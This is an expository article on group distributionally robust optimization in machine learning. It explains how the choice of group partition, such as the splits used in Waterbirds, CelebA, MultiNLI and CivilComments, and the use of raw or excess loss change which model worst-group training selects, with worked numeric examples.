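# How the choice of group partition decides the result of worst-group training

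## Worst-group training and the groups it needs

Worst-group training fits a machine-learning model to perform as well as possible on the group of examples where it performs worst. The loss is a score for how wrong a prediction is, and a group is a set of examples whose losses are averaged into one number. A group might be photographs with the same background or online comments that mention the same religion. Researchers use the method to stop a model from relying on a spurious attribute, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not where the model will be used. They also use it to stop a model from failing people whom the training data barely cover, and the two purposes often overlap. Both require someone to divide the data into groups before training, and a different division can produce a different model.

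### From the average to the worst group

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples. Suppose that 95% of the examples belong to group A and 5% to group B, and that the loss is the error rate. One model errs on 2% of group A and 60% of group B, so its average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%. A second model errs on 5% of A and 8% of B, for an average of 5.15%. ERM picks the first model, which is about 95% accurate overall but wrong on most of group B.

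Worst-group training compares 60% with 8% and takes the second model. The standard version is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Earlier work had applied it to changes in label frequencies and in the sources of text; Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, brought it to large neural networks. Their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))],$$

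where θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for the loss on one example with input x and label y, and $P_g$ for the distribution of examples in group g. In practice $L_g$ is the average loss over the group's training examples.

The name comes from a second way of reading the same formula. A robust method optimizes for the worst case in a set of data distributions that the model might be used on, called its uncertainty set. For group DRO, that set contains every mixture of the groups. If group g makes up a share $q_g$ of the future data, the model's expected loss is the weighted average $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on the worst group, so optimizing for the worst mixture is the same as optimizing for the worst group.

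In the example, if group B's share is s, the first model's error is 2% + 58s percentage points and the second's is 5% + 3s. The first model has the lower error only when s is below about 5.5%. ERM in effect assumes that B's share will stay near 5%, which may be a poor assumption. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical case in which the groups correspond to combinations of tests. Their shares depend on how often doctors ordered each combination, which changes with clinical practice.

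Group DRO protects only against changes in the groups' shares, so the choice of partition determines which future populations the training covers. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) altered a set of face photographs so that the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore them at test time. No mixture of the training groups contains blond men with glasses, so group DRO offers no guarantee for them. A wider uncertainty set, such as every distribution within some distance of the training data, would include more such shifts, but Sagawa and colleagues avoided it because the model may then devote its capacity to implausible worst cases.

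### The algorithm

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group alongside the model's parameters, and it alternates between updating the two. It first computes the current loss on a group's examples. It then multiplies the group's weight by an exponential of that loss and rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the update as

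$$q_g^{(t)} \propto q_g^{(t-1)} \exp\!\big(\nu\, \hat L_g(\theta^{(t-1)})\big),$$

where ν is a step size, t counts the steps and the hat marks an average over training examples. Last comes an ordinary gradient step on the model, in which each example counts in proportion to its group's weight.

Take two groups with equal starting weights, losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and a step size of 0.1. If the losses stayed fixed, the weight of the worse group would rise from 0.50 to 0.52 after one step, 0.71 after ten and 0.99 after fifty. In practice, as the model improves on the heavily weighted group, another group may become the worst and start to gain weight. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, treat the procedure as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the model to lower the loss and the other picks the weights to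 raise it.

Sagawa and colleagues chose a gradual update because they found that an earlier algorithm, which jumped to the worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings. For convex losses, which have no false minima where training can get stuck, they proved that the distance from the best achievable worst-group loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Their bound also grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. Soma and colleagues reduced that dependence to roughly the square root of the number of groups and showed that no algorithm can improve on their rate by more than a constant factor. Neural networks, which people train this way in practice, have non-convex losses, so neither guarantee strictly applies to them.

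Fixing the group weights in advance, for instance in inverse proportion to group size, is simpler than group DRO but can't always replace it. With convex losses, some set of fixed weights leads to the group DRO solution, but finding those weights requires solving the robust problem first. With non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a case with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

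### Four datasets and their groups

Most experiments on worst-group training use the same few datasets. For three of them, Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups the same way, by choosing a spurious attribute and making one group for each combination of attribute and label.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A model can do well on average by using the background. The four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, match this correlation exactly because the same people created the correlation and defined the groups.

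CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces annotated with many traits. Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute, citing research on the associations that vision models learn between labels and demographics. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men in the training images had blond hair. The annotations also cover eyeglasses, smiling and lipstick, so other partitions were available.

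MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Previous research had found that crowd workers tended to use words such as "never" and "nobody" when they wrote contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs by label and by whether they contained a negation word. Idrissi and colleagues found that 76.1% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the rest.

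CivilComments has a longer history, and more people shaped its groups. The comment platform Civil Comments closed in 2017 and released its archive of 1.8 million comments (*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, 2023). Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit had crowd workers rate the comments for toxicity and, for 450,000 of them, mark which identities on a list each comment mentioned (*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, 2019). The researchers wanted a list that covered many identities, that raters could apply accurately and that left enough examples of each identity to measure. They acknowledged that the list "is not comprehensive".

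*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of realistic distribution shifts, then reduced the list to eight identities. It merged Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist into "other religions", combined five gender and sexuality categories into "LGBTQ", and dropped psychiatric illness for lack of data. Sample size determined these groups as much as any theory of bias did. *WILDS* also split each identity by label, because a model can be equally accurate on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other.

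The resulting 16 groups do not form a partition, because a comment about Muslim women counts under both "Muslim" and "female", and a comment that mentions no identity belongs to no group. The groups are also based on whom a comment mentions, who may not be the person who wrote it.

| Dataset | Usual groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird type × background (4) | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
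| CelebA | hair color × gender (4) | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | sentence relation × negation word (6) | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |
| CivilComments | toxicity × identity mentioned (16, overlapping) | 269,038 | 520 toxic comments on other religions (test set) |

These choices were still in use in 2026. *ProME* (2026) tests a new method on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) measures performance on CivilComments by the lowest accuracy among 16 overlapping combinations of identity and label.

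### Why the weights need regularization

A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so reweighting the groups changes almost nothing, and the ERM solution is already nearly optimal for group DRO. A gap between training and test performance remains, and it can be far wider for a group of 56 images than for one of several thousand.

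Sagawa and colleagues showed this by training the same networks in different ways. Under standard settings, both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy even on the worst group. The researchers then kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalizing large parameters much more strongly (up to 10,000 times the usual coefficient) or by stopping training early, after a single pass through the images for Waterbirds and CelebA. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the usual groups.

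| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Standard, group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty, ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Strong penalty, group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping, ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Early stopping, group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Regularization alone makes ERM less accurate on the rare groups. A regularized network can no longer fit every training example, and ERM keeps average loss lowest by fitting the large groups at the expense of small ones, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. Group DRO improves accuracy on the rare groups instead, typically losing a few points of average accuracy. It usually needs extra regularization to do so, but on Waterbirds it gained 17 points of worst-group accuracy under standard settings.

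Zhai and colleagues later proved a version of the result. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, every gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one model reachable in this way fits all the examples under squared loss. ERM and group DRO therefore both arrive at that model, even though they weight the examples differently during training. The proof extends to very wide neural networks, and it shows that a regularization penalty helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. It does not cover early stopping, one of the two remedies that worked for Sagawa and colleagues.

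After a wider search over settings, Sagawa and colleagues reported that group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for ERM. Fixed weights came close to group DRO on the image datasets but reached only 64.8% on MultiNLI, below ERM.

Later work did not reproduce all of those margins. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random settings per method and got 85.5% from ERM on Waterbirds, less than two points behind group DRO, so part of the original gain on images probably came from an undertuned baseline. On MultiNLI, group DRO kept its advantage, with 78.0% against 67.6% for ERM. By 2026, established methods performed so similarly when only the groups' shares changed that *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* left that case out of its experiments. Group DRO is still competitive.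 In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), it generally corrected models more strongly than a method that refits only the last layer on balanced data, though it took longer and on one dataset lowered accuracy for the majority groups.

### Three uses of groups

Developers use groups in model selection and evaluation as well as in training. They normally train many candidate models, with different penalties and stopping points, and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. They then report that model's lowest accuracy over some list of groups in the test data. The finished model needs no group labels to make a prediction.

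Idrissi and colleagues compared seven training methods across the four datasets. When they removed group labels from the validation data and selected models by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by between 10 and 24 points, depending on the method. Removing the labels from training had a much smaller effect. The best method that trained without them averaged 76.2%, against 80.5% for group DRO. A method that "needs no groups" may therefore still depend heavily on them for model selection. *Change is Hard* (2023) separates the cases in which group attributes are available for both training and validation, for validation only, or for neither. In the last case, selection uses worst-class accuracy.

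Waterbirds makes tuning easier for every method than it would be in most applications. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in its validation and test sets so that they could measure the rare groups reliably, and they warned that tuning on a skewed validation set would be noisier. Few practitioners can create more examples of their rarest group to balance a validation set this way.

The three uses do not have to share one set of groups. On CivilComments, Koh and colleagues scored models on the 16 overlapping groups, where ERM had 92.2% average accuracy and 56.0% on the worst group. For training they needed groups that do not overlap, and one of their partitions separated toxic from non-toxic comments. Idrissi and colleagues trained group DRO on four coarse groups, defined by toxicity and by whether a comment mentioned any listed identity.

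The algorithm does not produce these divisions. Sagawa and colleagues assumed that every training example comes with a group label, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) likewise starts with data already partitioned into "given, nonempty groups". Soma and colleagues acknowledged that groups may be hard to define in practice. Koh and colleagues observed that group DRO relies heavily on the choice of groups and left the effect of other choices to future work. The people who defined the groups in Waterbirds knew the correlation because they had created it. Where nobody has that knowledge, it is unclear who should choose the partition and on what grounds.

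## How redrawing the groups changes which model wins

A small example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on that choice. Suppose a health service wants to predict an illness from patients' records. Attribute A is the clinic that a patient attends (a1 or a2), and attribute B is the patient's age group (b1 for younger patients, b2 for older ones). Together they divide the patients into four cells of equal size. Training can produce four models, T, R, S and Q, with these error rates:

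| Model | a1b1 | a1b2 | a2b1 | a2b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| S | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

T is nearly perfect in three cells but fails on older patients at clinic a2. R works better at clinic a1 than at a2, S works better for younger patients than for older ones, and Q is equally mediocre for everyone.

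Because the cells are the same size, a group's loss is the plain average of its cells' losses. For instance, T's loss at clinic a2 is (0.02 + 0.80)/2 = 0.41. The next table gives each model's worst-group loss under four partitions.

| Partition | T | R | S | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.215 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.30 | T |
| Split by A | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.30 | S |
| Split by B | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.30 | R |
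| Split by both | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.30 | Q |

Each partition has a different winner, although the patients and models stay the same. S wins when patients are split by clinic because each clinic has as many younger patients as older ones, so S's poor results for older patients and better results for younger ones average to 0.24 at both clinics. Splitting by age averages out R's gap between the clinics in the same way.

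Q wins under the finest partition, but S is the better choice for anyone who cares about each clinic's overall error rate, which is 0.24 with S and 0.30 with Q. Moving from S to Q lowers the error rate for older patients from 0.38 to 0.30 but raises it for younger patients from 0.10 to 0.30.

The winner changes with the partition because no available model has a low loss in every cell. A fifth model with a loss of 0.05 in every cell would win under all four partitions.

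### The refinement rule

From top to bottom of the table, no model's worst-group loss falls when a partition splits the groups of the one before it. This holds for any model and any data. Suppose a refinement divides group g into parts h, and part h contains a share $w_h$ of the group's examples. Then

$$L_g(\theta)=\sum_h w_h L_h(\theta)\ \le\ \max_h L_h(\theta), \qquad w_h\ge 0,\quad \sum_h w_h=1.$$

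The equality only restates how averages work. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, use it to write a population's loss in terms of its groups' losses. The inequality holds because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The coarse group with the highest loss therefore has at least one part whose loss is at least as high, so splitting groups can raise a model's worst-group loss but cannot lower it.

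Splitting groups also cannot lower the best achievable worst-group loss. The best model for the fine partition has a worst loss over the coarse groups that is no higher than its worst loss over the fine ones, and the best model for the coarse partition does at least as well on the coarse groups. In the example, the best achievable worst-group loss rises from 0.215 to 0.23 or 0.24, and then to 0.30, as the partition gets finer.

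A lower worst-group loss therefore doesn't show that a model is better if the two losses come from different partitions. Q's 0.30 is in one respect a stronger result than S's 0.24, because it limits the loss of every group formed by merging cells. S's 0.24 only loosely limits the losses of groups inside each clinic. If losses cannot be negative, a part that makes up a share $w_h$ of a group with loss $L_g$ has a loss of at most $L_g/w_h$. For half of a clinic's patients, that limit is 0.48. For 5% of them it is 4.8, which is uninformative for an error rate because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

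The rule doesn't apply to two partitions when neither refines the other, as with the splits by A and by B. Which of these splits is harsher depends on the model. R's worst-group result is 0.36 under A and 0.23 under B, while S's is 0.24 under A and 0.38 under B. Both splits are coarser than the four cells, so a model's worst group under either split can do no worse than its worst cell.

Omitting a group from the objective removes its influence entirely, whereas merging it with another group still counts it in proportion to its share. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that every partition with two or more groups contains at least one group whose omission has one of two consequences. Either ERM is optimal for the remaining groups, or some optimal model for them has a higher loss on the omitted group than ERM does. Both cases occur among the four cells. If developers omit a2b2, T, which is also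 the ERM model, wins with a worst loss of 0.02. If they omit a1b1, Q wins, and the error rate for patients in that cell is 0.30, compared with 0.02 under ERM. The theorem guarantees only that at least one such group exists, so omitting a group does not necessarily harm it.

### From one group to one group per example

If all the data form one group, the largest group loss is the average loss, and worst-group training becomes ERM. If every example is its own group, training minimizes the largest loss on any single example. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) compare these two objectives in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* and point out that both have the same solutions whenever some model has zero loss on every example.

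When no model fits everything, the finest partition can become useless. If the loss is the error rate, a single mistake raises the maximum to 1. Each of the four models in the example misdiagnoses somebody, so all four score 1 and the objective cannot rank them. With other losses, one outlier, such as a mislabeled record, can determine the solution. In experiments on synthetic data, *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017) found that minimizing the maximum worked very well when a boundary could separate the classes perfectly, but was easily disrupted by outliers. Minimizing the average was less sensitive to outliers, but it could misclassify examples close to the boundary, especially in imbalanced data.

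Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler nevertheless defend minimizing the maximum error over individual examples when data mix typical and rare cases. They construct inputs with two coordinates. The first is tiny but always has the same sign as the label. The second is large and has the same sign as the label in typical examples, but the opposite sign in rare ones. A model that uses only the second coordinate misclassifies exactly the rare examples, so its average error is low if they are rare enough, but its maximum error is 1. Minimizing the maximum error therefore rules out this model as soon as the training data contain one rare example. They show that, under suitable conditions, a few rare examples are enough to learn a model that is accurate on both kinds. Their argument assumes that some model classifies every example correctly, and they propose modified versions of the method for data with outliers.

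Some objectives lie between the two limits. Soma and colleagues warn that a few outlier groups can make group DRO's objective trivial, and they describe a cap on the weight of any one group. With one example per group, this cap turns the objective into CVaR, the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest losses. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on how far such capped objectives can differ between training data and new data, for any partition. The general bound is uninformative when each group has one example, so the paper analyzes that case separately.

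### The geometry of mixtures

Another way to see why A and B lead to different models is to compare their uncertainty sets. If the distribution of patients in each cell is a point, the mixtures of two distributions lie on the line between their points, and the mixtures of all four cells fill a tetrahedron with the cells at its corners. Clinic a1 is the midpoint of the edge between a1b1 and a1b2, and clinic a2 is the midpoint of the opposite edge. Splitting by A therefore protects against the populations on the line between those two midpoints. Splitting by B protects against those on the line between the midpoints of another pair of opposite edges.

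The two lines cross at the center of the tetrahedron, which is the training population and the only point ERM optimizes for. The split by A covers any change in the clinics' shares, but half of the patients are older in every population on its line. If 80% of patients were older, S's loss would rise from 0.24 to 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.324, which is worse than Q's 0.30. S is better than Q as long as less than about 71% of patients are older. A developer who expects the clinics to grow at different rates but the age mix to stay stable has a good reason to split by A alone.

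In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) explain the same limitation in terms of weights. Group DRO assigns one weight to each whole group, so it cannot reweight the subgroups inside it. If the partition is imperfect and its groups mix the subgroups that matter, weakening a spurious correlation in one group can strengthen it in another. They propose a larger uncertainty set, so that training also reweights individual examples within each group.

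Reweighting a group also reweights the other traits common in it. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives an example from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The usual four groups combined the label with a spurious attribute, but they were unbalanced in a third attribute outside the original correlation. Reweighting them created a new correlation between the third attribute and the label. A finer partition that also split on the third attribute worked best.

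A split enlarges the uncertainty set only if the resulting parts have different distributions. If someone assigns a clinic's patients to two lists by coin toss, both lists have the same distribution as the clinic, so the set of mixtures does not change. In a finite sample, the two lists differ by chance, so the maximum group loss partly reflects sampling noise. Under one variant of group DRO, a random split changes the objective even without this noise. Sagawa and colleagues suggested adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a tunable constant, to allow for the larger gap between training and test loss in small groups. Halving a group multiplies that term by about 1.4.

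Finer partitions generally need more data too, though how much more depends on how many groups have losses close to the worst. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) studies convex problems in which, for any model, a few groups have clearly higher losses than the rest. For a very precise solution, the amount of data needed then depends mostly on the number of those high-loss groups instead of the total number of groups. Splitting a group that every plausible model already serves well may therefore require little extra data.

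In practice, changing the partition doesn't always affect the outcome as sharply as in the four-model example. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tested a variant of group DRO on a language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, annotating passages with codes and sub-codes. Grouping the annotations by code gave the best overall results, but grouping by sub-code, or by both at once, came close. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* also reports similar results as its groups became finer. It attributes this to the distance between the reweighted data and the comparison distribution, which stayed about the same. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) changed only the groups used for scoring and found that its method generally kept its strong worst-group performance. These results fit the geometry, since a new partition changes the winner only if it adds or removes populations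 on which the candidate models rank differently. Ignoring the choice of partition is still risky, because developers rarely know beforehand whether a split will do this.

### Groups of unequal difficulty

A group may have a high loss because the model fits it worse than it could, or because the inputs do not predict its outcomes well. Group DRO treats both cases the same way. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 0.30 on a hard group and 0.05 on an easy one. Model U has losses of 0.30 on the hard group and 0.25 on the easy group, while Model V has losses of 0.31 and 0.06. Group DRO selects U because its worst-group loss is lower, even though U's loss is only 0.01 lower than V's on the hard group and is 0.19 higher on the easy group. The hard group has the higher loss under both models, so it ends up with almost all the weight.

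For linear regression with squared error, *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact condition for this. Group DRO returns one group's best model when that model's error on the group is at least as large as its error on every other group, even if other models would serve those groups much better. U meets the condition, since 0.30 is larger than 0.25.

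The partition can create this problem by isolating the hard cases. If the hard and easy groups were the same size, merging them would give U a loss of 0.275 and V a loss of 0.185, so V would win.

Researchers usually address the problem with excess loss, which is a model's loss on a group minus the lowest loss any available model achieves on that group. U's excess losses are 0 and 0.20 and V's are both 0.01, so minimizing the larger excess loss selects V. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, describe the subtraction as removing each group's intrinsic difficulty, which makes the remaining losses easier to compare.

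Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use coins to show how minimizing the worst raw loss differs from minimizing the worst excess loss. Each coin lands heads with some probability μ between 1/2 and 1, and a single number f must predict every coin under squared loss. The expected loss is f² − 2μf + μ, and the excess over the best prediction for that coin is (f − μ)². Minimizing the worst raw loss gives f = 1/2, which is the best prediction for the fair coin, the noisiest in the family. For a coin that always lands heads, that prediction has an excess loss of 1/4. Minimizing the worst excess loss gives f = 3/4, the midpoint of the range, and reduces the worst excess loss to 1/16.

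The advantage of excess-loss training over group DRO seems to depend on whether noise differs between groups. In tests on CelebA, *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) found that its excess-loss method did better than group DRO when added noise made some groups' data noisier than others'. Without the added noise, it did slightly worse, even though both methods were scored on excess loss.

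Excess loss can also favor a worse model. Agarwal and Zhang give a case with two groups and three models:

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f3 | slightly above 0.5 | 0.4 | slightly above 0.5 |

Excess loss selects f2, which is marginally better than f3 on group 1 and far worse on group 2. Group DRO selects f3, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. Excess loss selects f2 because both models fall far short of f1's perfect score on group 1, so the comparison between them depends only on that group.

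Using excess loss also raises an ethical objection, because the lowest achievable loss depends on the data and models that developers happen to have. If a clinic keeps poor records, its patients are harder to diagnose from those records, and excess loss subtracts out that disadvantage. Training on raw loss can still put more weight on those patients, although reweighting can't supply the missing information.

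Which model wins still depends on the partition when the models are compared by excess loss. The next table shows the excess loss for the same four models, calculated as each model's loss on a group minus the lowest loss any of the four achieves on that group.

| Partition | T | R | S | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.085 | T |
| Split by A | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.28 | R |
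| Split by B | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 | S |
| Split by both | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.28 | Q |

Each partition still has a different winner, but R and S have swapped places. T's error rate at clinic a1 is only 0.02, so S's rate of 0.24 there now gives it a large excess loss, and S no longer wins the split by clinic. The refinement rule still holds, because the best single model for a coarse group cannot have a lower loss than the weighted average of the losses of the best separate models for its parts. The coarse group's excess loss is therefore at most the weighted average of its parts' excess losses.

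Mo and colleagues describe this dependence geometrically for linear regression. If the inputs have the same spread and correlations in every group, each group's best set of coefficients is a point, and the excess-loss solution is the center of the smallest circle (in suitably scaled coordinates) enclosing all the points. With one coefficient and two groups at 0 and 2, the solution is 1. Splitting the second group into equal halves whose best coefficients are 1 and 3 moves the solution to 1.5.

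The winner depends on the reference as well as the partition. Some methods subtract the loss of a single reference model instead of each group's lowest loss, and Mo and colleagues observe that this pulls the result toward the reference model. Under the split by clinic, subtracting T's losses makes T the winner, because no other model has as low a loss at clinic a1. Subtracting Q's losses lowers the loss at both clinics by 0.30, so S wins, as it does with raw loss. Subtracting each clinic's lowest loss makes R the winner.

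Developers must also estimate each group's lowest achievable loss, which they seldom know. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm solves another ERM problem at every iteration, which Zhang and colleagues consider too much computation for large datasets. Their alternative trains a separate model for each group alongside the main one and updates the estimates during training, with guarantees for convex losses. If a network can fit every training example, the lowest training loss in each group is close to zero, so subtracting it leaves the objective almost unchanged. Developers then need to estimate the minimum on held-out data or use a more limited reference model, and either choice can change which group counts as the worst.

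## The view that groups should follow the cause of the errors

Researchers who study spurious correlations choose groups so that training can counteract a false cue. They group CelebA by gender and Waterbirds by background only because these attributes predict the label in the training images. On this view, the attributes need no moral or legal significance, and any attribute unconnected to the false cue should be left out of the partition.

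The groups should cross the spurious attribute with the label, because neither is enough alone. If Waterbirds were grouped only by background, training could raise the weight of the water photographs, but most birds on water would still be waterbirds, so the background would still help predict the bird type. Grouping only by bird type also fails, because 95% of waterbirds are on water whatever weight they get. With all four combinations as groups, training can raise the weight of waterbirds on land separately. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes the intuition behind reweighting as giving every group the same total weight. Waterbirds then make up half the total weight on each background, so the background no longer predicts the bird type.

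*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. In its formula, worst-group error rises as the classifier relies more on differences between settings among examples with the same label, and falls as it relies more on differences between labels within one setting. Measuring the two kinds of reliance separately requires groups defined by both label and setting.

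### Which partitions can break the correlation

Zhou and colleagues turned this reasoning into a test for partitions. They imagine an ideal distribution in which every combination of spurious attribute a and label y is equally common:

$$p_{\text{ideal}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|\,|\mathcal Y|}\sum_{a,y} p(\cdot\mid a,y),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\mathcal Y|$ are the numbers of attribute values and labels. A partition passes the test if some mixture of its groups equals this distribution. A clean partition, with one group per combination, passes as long as the training data contain every combination. Group DRO doesn't necessarily train on the equal mixture, because it puts weight wherever the loss is highest. But the ideal distribution lies in its uncertainty set, so the model's loss there cannot exceed its worst-group loss. In an imperfect partition, groups contain several combinations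 each, and no mixture of them equals the ideal distribution.

A combination missing from the training data also makes the test impossible to pass. Park and colleagues removed one of the four combinations of label and color from ColorMNIST, a set of colored digits. Group DRO reached 44.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with about 73% when all four were present and the correlation was moderately strong. Their method, which adds a penalty based on their formula, reached 59.6%.

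Zhou and colleagues illustrate an imperfect partition with two equally large groups, which are easier to picture as birds. In group 1, half of the birds on land and all of the birds on water are waterbirds. In group 2, none of the birds on land and half of the birds on water are waterbirds. If land and water are equally common in both groups, the share of waterbirds on each background depends on group 1's weight as follows:

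| Weight of group 1 | Waterbirds among birds on land | Waterbirds among birds on water |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

Raising group 1's weight makes land a weaker sign of a landbird but water a stronger sign of a waterbird. Raising group 2's weight does the reverse. If group 1 has weight q, the waterbirds' share is q/2 on land and (1 + q)/2 on water, so the gap is 50 percentage points whatever the weights. Group DRO cannot break the correlation, because that would require giving more weight to group 2's landbirds on water without also giving more to its landbirds on land.

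### Clean and imperfect groups in practice

Zhou and colleagues tested the argument on three datasets. They trained models on a clean and an imperfect partition of each, but always measured accuracy on the clean groups. For CelebA, they built an imperfect partition with two conflicting groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired men | 65,487 | 1,387 |
| Dark-haired women | 22,880 | 48,749 |
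| Blond men | 0 | 1,387 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 0 |

In group 1 every man has dark hair, and in group 2 every woman does. For MultiNLI, the negation words are split into two sets, with "nobody" and "nothing" in the first and "no" and "never" in the second. One training group contains all sentence pairs without negation. In another, words from the first set always appear in contradictions and words from the second set never do. The last group reverses this pattern.

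The third dataset, about 100,000 tweets labeled as abusive, hateful, spam or normal, had a more natural imperfect partition. Earlier research had found that toxicity labels correlate with features of minority dialects. Zhou and colleagues used a classifier to assign each tweet to one of four English dialects and grouped the tweets by dialect alone. By their counts, 60% of the tweets in African American English are labeled abusive, compared with 18% of those in White-aligned English. Reweighting the dialects does not change either percentage.

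The next table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs. Resampling draws equally from every group. The greedy version of group DRO gives the worst groups as much weight as a cap allows, while the standard version changes the weights gradually.

| Method | CelebA, clean | CelebA, imperfect | MultiNLI, clean | MultiNLI, imperfect | Tweets, clean | Tweets, imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
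| ERM (uses no groups) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Resampling | 86.8% | 44.2% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 55.4% | 26.1% |
| Group DRO, standard | 86.1% | 42.9% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 56.0% | 35.2% |
| Group DRO, greedy | 88.2% | 46.0% | 75.1% | 70.3% | 56.8% | 36.2% |
| Group-conditional DRO | 88.8% | 82.9% | 77.8% | 75.3% | 57.3% | 48.4% |

With imperfect groups, group DRO did little better than ERM on CelebA and the tweets and slightly worse on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy on CelebA, about 96%, was also almost the same as ERM's, so the groups barely affected the result.

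Zhou and colleagues designed the CelebA and MultiNLI partitions to be adversarial, so those results show how badly a partition can fail but not how often partitions fail in practice. The tweet results are better evidence about practice, because someone worried about dialect bias could easily group by dialect. Doing so gained at most two points over ERM, compared with about 22 for groups that also used the label. But part of the clean partitions' advantage comes from the scoring, because their training groups closely matched the groups used to measure accuracy. Group DRO was therefore optimizing nearly the same quantity that Zhou and colleagues reported.

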